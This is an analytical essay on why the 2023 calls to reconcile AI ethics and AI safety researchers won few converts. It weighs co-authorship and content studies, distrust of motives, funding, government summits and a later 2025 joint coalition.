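Some people worried about extinction from AI have started looking for allies outside Washington's policy organisations. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of billionaires' political power, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares had recently turned to campaigning after years of treating public persuasion as a distraction. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer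 that safety advocates would never match the industry's money unless they allied with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres.

Leicht feared that such a movement would drop extinction from its demands, because other issues attract bigger crowds. A 2025 poll that Transformer cites gives some support to both men, since extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. The issue of extinction may need a coalition to get any attention from legislators, but it would also be the easiest demand for that coalition to give up.

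For example, residents who object to a data centre behind the local school could campaign against it with people who want to slow AI development because they fear extinction. If the company agreed to build in another county, the residents would have won, but their allies would be no safer.

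## Why the calls won few converts in 2023

The calls seem to have changed few minds in 2023, although nobody appears to have asked researchers for their views before and after. Strictly, a convert would be someone who had opposed working with the other side and then agreed to it. No well-known critic of the extinction statement seems to have changed position that year. Arvind Narayanan publicly gave up the distraction claim in 2025, and the coalitions that defended state AI laws formed two years after the first calls for reconciliation.

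Converts would write papers together, discuss one another's work, campaign together and persuade governments to act on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Governments did name both by the end of the year, but joint campaigns were rare. The two clearest examples, the Princeton group's recommendations in June and the October letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, came from people who were already willing to cooperate.

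Research takes longer to change because a paper can take a year to write and publish. Brauner and Chan published in August and Bristow and colleagues in December, so two later studies are better evidence about joint research than anything from 2023 could be.

### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured collaboration by co-authorship. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45 percent matched only safety keywords, 46 percent matched only ethics keywords, and the other 609 papers matched both.

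They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 percent joined two people in the same field. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because it counts each link between the fields once, while the two separate figures both include that link. For every 100 links between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1 percent, are within a field.

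This calculation doesn't account for authors whose work matched both sets of keywords, who make up 51 percent of the 4,564 people in the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out or assigned each one to a single field. The headline figure therefore doesn't show how many established authors had touched on both subjects. But one stray keyword could put an author in the mixed group, so many of them may not have been connecting the two subjects.

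Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from a few authors having very many co-authors. The divide shows more clearly in a different test, though the gap is modest. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

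### Who discusses whom

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers, which included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave almost every paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high.

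| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field. By this measure, the two fields mostly ignored each other. Attempts to reconcile them were rare, and outright attacks were even rarer.

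The scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

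They also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but a low score cannot show intent. A fifth of the disengaged papers are about robustness, meaning how well a model performs under attack or on unexpected inputs. Researchers writing about robustness have no particular reason to mention extinction or discrimination.

Researchers in the two fields rarely discuss each other's work, though both groups study misleading benchmarks, opaque training data, weak governance and how to teach machines human values. They tend to ask different questions about these topics. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on, while a safety researcher may want to know what is happening inside the model. Other topics belong mostly to one field. For example, only the ethics papers dealt with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions,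 and work on self-improving systems appeared almost entirely in the safety papers.

Papers that engaged with or combined the two fields seldom rejected a risk or remedy outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a model to classify 1,254 instances in which such papers discussed a risk or a remedy. The model labeled 71 percent as endorsements and only about 17 instances as rejections. Many of the endorsements may be of ideas from the writers' own field, and nobody checked the model's labels against a human's. Still, the results suggest that these writers disagreed more about emphasis than about whether the other field's problems existed.

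Neither study shows why the calls of 2023 failed. Almost half of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied date from 2024 and 2025, after the quarrel, while the ethics papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied go back to 2018. The main results pool all the years, so they cannot show whether the gap was widening in 2023. Researchers also work with people who share their methods even when they have no hostility towards other groups, and a comparison with two neighbouring fields that never quarrelled would show how much of the gap is ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out funding, lobbying and the social life of the two communities, which they accept may be the main drivers of confrontation.

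### Denying that there was anything to reconcile

In July 2023, Bender rejected the idea that the dispute was a split, saying that the two sides had never been a single community (*Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*, 2023).

The history mostly supports her. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines, and quotes a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Bristow and colleagues describe research on discrimination by algorithms as growing out of work on fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. In many cases the two communities had barely dealt with each other.

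But this is an objection to the word "schism" more than to the proposal. Futerman was asking for a joint campaign, and groups with different histories often form alliances. Bender's view that people worried about existential risk were "not natural allies" is more damaging, because it concerns what the two groups want. Someone who thinks AI companies do harm by exaggerating their products' power may see a person warning of all-powerful AI as part of the problem.

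Other critics denied that the catastrophic risks were real. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, calling existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, a plan to work on both agendas wastes the effort it spends on catastrophic risk. Pointing out that the two kinds of harm have common causes cannot persuade someone who thinks only one kind will happen.

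It is unclear how many researchers agreed with Bender or Whittaker. Raji, Chowdhury and Barocas, who had all built their careers studying algorithmic harm, had signed recommendations alongside safety researchers weeks before Bender's essay.

### Distrust of motives

Gebru and Torres went further and questioned the other side's aims. They used the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. The older ones look forward to people enhancing themselves with technology, merging with machines or settling space. Much of the AI safety field came out of effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism, here meaning an online community devoted to reasoning better. Bristow and colleagues report the charge that concern about extinction is rooted in eugenics, and that this ideology undermines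 the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the whole research programme.

Anyone who thinks the other side doesn't deserve to look respectable has a reason to refuse cooperation even where both sides want the same law, because campaigning together makes the other side look respectable. The calls for reconciliation mostly argued that the two sides' interests overlapped, which did not address this objection.

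The people accused called the charge unfair. Some researchers, including a few outside the safety community, also replied that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They are right that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. But an ethics researcher choosing whom to campaign with also has to consider whether she trusts them, and she can think the risk deserves study without trusting the people who study it to decide who gets protected.

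Some of the distrust had more ordinary causes. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers saw the catastrophic-risk community as dominated by highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, and accused some of its political advisers of conflicts of interest. They also felt badly treated. Futerman's *We are fighting a shared battle* recalls that Google had sacked prominent members of its ethics team for speaking out about language models, and that Microsoft had sacked a whole ethics team. People who had taken such risks then watched others get front-page coverage for warnings about the future and, in some cases, gloat about it.

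People worried about extinction had grievances too. They complained that critics did not answer their arguments, and some felt they were being punished socially and professionally for raising the danger in good faith. They also feared that fixing algorithmic harms alone might be futile if AI went on to cause extinction. That view is coherent for someone who expects that outcome, but it was unlikely to appeal to people working on algorithmic harms.

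It is hard to tell how much of the distrust caused the disagreement and how much resulted from it, because people often suspect the motives of those they already think are wrong. Confrontation was rare in academic papers, which suggests that open hostility came from a minority, but the studies did not cover the press and social media, where the quarrel largely took place.

### Separate forums, careers and vocabularies

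*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies the safety community that Ahmed described at the Stanford workshop. It shows how someone enters that community through the example of an imagined computer science student, who joins a university group and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines cleverer than people. The student follows the community's forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on those forums.

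An AI safety researcher could spend years learning about AI's dangers without meeting anyone who audits hiring software. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that these researchers avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

This separation affected who saw the calls. Futerman, Hausenloy and the Center for AI Safety all published on websites that few people who study discrimination had much reason to visit. Brauner and Chan in *TIME* and Lazar and Nelson in *Science* could reach a far wider audience.

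Readers who did see the calls might still have understood them differently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety researchers often describe their field in ways that conflict with the simple idea that it is about preventing harm from AI. Engineers complain that ethicists' demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller treat this objection as one of the two main obstacles to collaboration.

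The communities also seem to disagree about what developers can do. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers expect developers to address social problems, even though these are harder to solve than technical ones. Safety researchers doubt that developers will solve even the technical ones. When a safety researcher says that competition makes dangerous AI hard to prevent, an ethics researcher may hear this as an excuse for the companies.

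Ahmed and colleagues chose to study only the safety community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has done equivalent research on AI ethics, so it is unclear whether that community is just as closed. Separation between the communities also better explains why some people never noticed the calls than why others rejected them. Bender and Gebru, for example, knew a good deal about the people they were criticising.

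### Money and access

Ahmed and colleagues link part of the safety community's rise to the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In 2022 it paid for organisations, research and media projects that helped spread the community's ideas. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved, but the community remained strong.

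Ethics researchers complained that the safety side was better organised, and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs, according to Bristow and colleagues. Some on the safety side denied that there was an imbalance.

A funding imbalance could discourage both sides from cooperating. The poorer side might fear that the richer one would set the priorities for any joint project, and the richer side might not think it needed a partner. Brauner and Chan's proposal to take money from work on making AI smarter would have avoided some of these problems, but the money belonged to companies and governments, so Brauner and Chan could only ask for it.

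There is little evidence that unequal funding kept the two sides apart. Whether one side was much richer depends on what one counts, because lists of philanthropic grants leave out university posts in technology ethics and companies' responsible-AI teams. A lack of money also does not usually keep organisations out of coalitions, and small groups often join them because they cannot afford to campaign alone.

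### Governments did not need the two sides to agree

On 4 September 2023, the UK government announced that its summit at Bletchley Park would focus on the risks of frontier AI. Three days later, its Frontier AI Taskforce reported that it was hiring technical experts "at start-up speed".

In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, professors at the University of Edinburgh, objected that the government was treating safety as a technical problem. They pointed out that engineers had once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies around the average man, which left women much more likely to die in crashes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, devices for measuring blood oxygen often missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin. Vallor and Luger asked who had decided that the systems left out of the summit were "low risk", and for whom.

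Vallor and Luger called safety work vital and urgent, and they co-directed a publicly funded programme called Bridging Responsible AI Divides. So the summit's agenda had alienated people who were already trying to connect different kinds of expertise.

Supporters of the catastrophic-risk agenda had little need to make concessions, because they had obtained a summit and a taskforce without help from ethics researchers. The reverse had happened in the United States in 2022, when the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as Wang describes it, treated safety as a matter of audits, careful use of data, and harms such as discrimination.

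By the end of 2023, however, official language often covered both agendas, as in President Biden's executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and Kamala Harris's speech. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a concept loose enough for groups to work with even though they define it differently.

The reconcilers got much of what they wanted within months, if success means official recognition of both kinds of harm. But nothing shows that officials took the idea from the calls, and they could recognize both harms even if the two communities were not talking to each other. A civil servant can write one section on discrimination and another on biological weapons after separate meetings with different people. This resembles what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalized coexistence, in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. Giving each side its own section may also remove a reason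 for them to cooperate.

The summit cannot explain the cool response to calls that appeared between March and August, because the government did not announce the summit's agenda until September.

### Who made the offer, and what it cost them

Many of the calls came from people worried about catastrophe. Of the seven published between June and December, three came from that side alone and one was a joint letter. The other three came from academics and independent researchers outside both camps, including Bristow and colleagues, who worked at King's College London, at Loyola University Chicago or independently. No organisation working mainly on present harms issued a call on its own.

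In the later research, too, more of the bridging came from the safety side. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as critical bridging, 38 came from the safety collection and 21 from the ethics collection. This may be partly because the safety collection includes preprints, whose authors may have more room to discuss other fields.

Reconciliation also required a larger concession from ethics researchers than from people worried about extinction, few of whom denied that present harms mattered. Häggström quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that digital intelligence replacing humanity is a more serious threat than bias, but that people still need to confront bias urgently. To make the matching statement, ethics researchers would have had to grant that extinction was a real enough prospect to deserve serious attention, which many of them disputed.

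Häggström's 2024 essay shows how a friendly writer can make this worse. He writes that when ethicists give arguments against existential risk, the arguments tend to fail on inspection, and he then looks for psychological reasons why ethicists hold their views. He may be right about some of the arguments, but people seldom warm to someone who explains their opinions that way.

The calls made some concessions. The Center for AI Safety endorsed proposals from the AI Now Institute, and Futerman asked his readers to oppose OpenAI and DeepMind. Calls from outside both camps don't seem to have won over any more of the critics, so who made the calls cannot have been the only problem.

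### Which explanations fit best

In May 2025, Gebru's institute and Encode signed the same letter as part of a coalition against pre-emption, because Congress was about to block laws that both wanted to keep. The two communities still had their own forums and funders, and studies of their papers, which run into 2025, found them far apart. Separate institutions and unequal money therefore did not rule out cooperation, although they probably made it slower and less likely.

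In 2023 there was no comparable threat with a deadline. Each side could lobby for its own priorities, and governments were willing to listen to them separately. That seems the best explanation for why researchers and campaigners without strong feelings about the quarrel did so little in response to the calls. Even if they agreed completely, they had nothing in particular to do right away.

That explanation does not account for the best-known critics, who gave their reasons. Bender, Gebru and Torres rejected the premise or the other side's motives, and their statements are more direct evidence than anything available for the other explanations. The organisations behind the extinction statement and the pause letter did not sign the 2025 letter, which also fits with distrust. They may have had unrelated reasons, but nothing suggests that the distrust had gone.

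Better terms might have won over some of the people between these two groups, who had doubts about the other side but had not ruled out working with it. Some ethics researchers wanted the catastrophic-risk side to admit that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. Hardly anyone on that side did, so it is impossible to say how many people a more generous offer would have persuaded.
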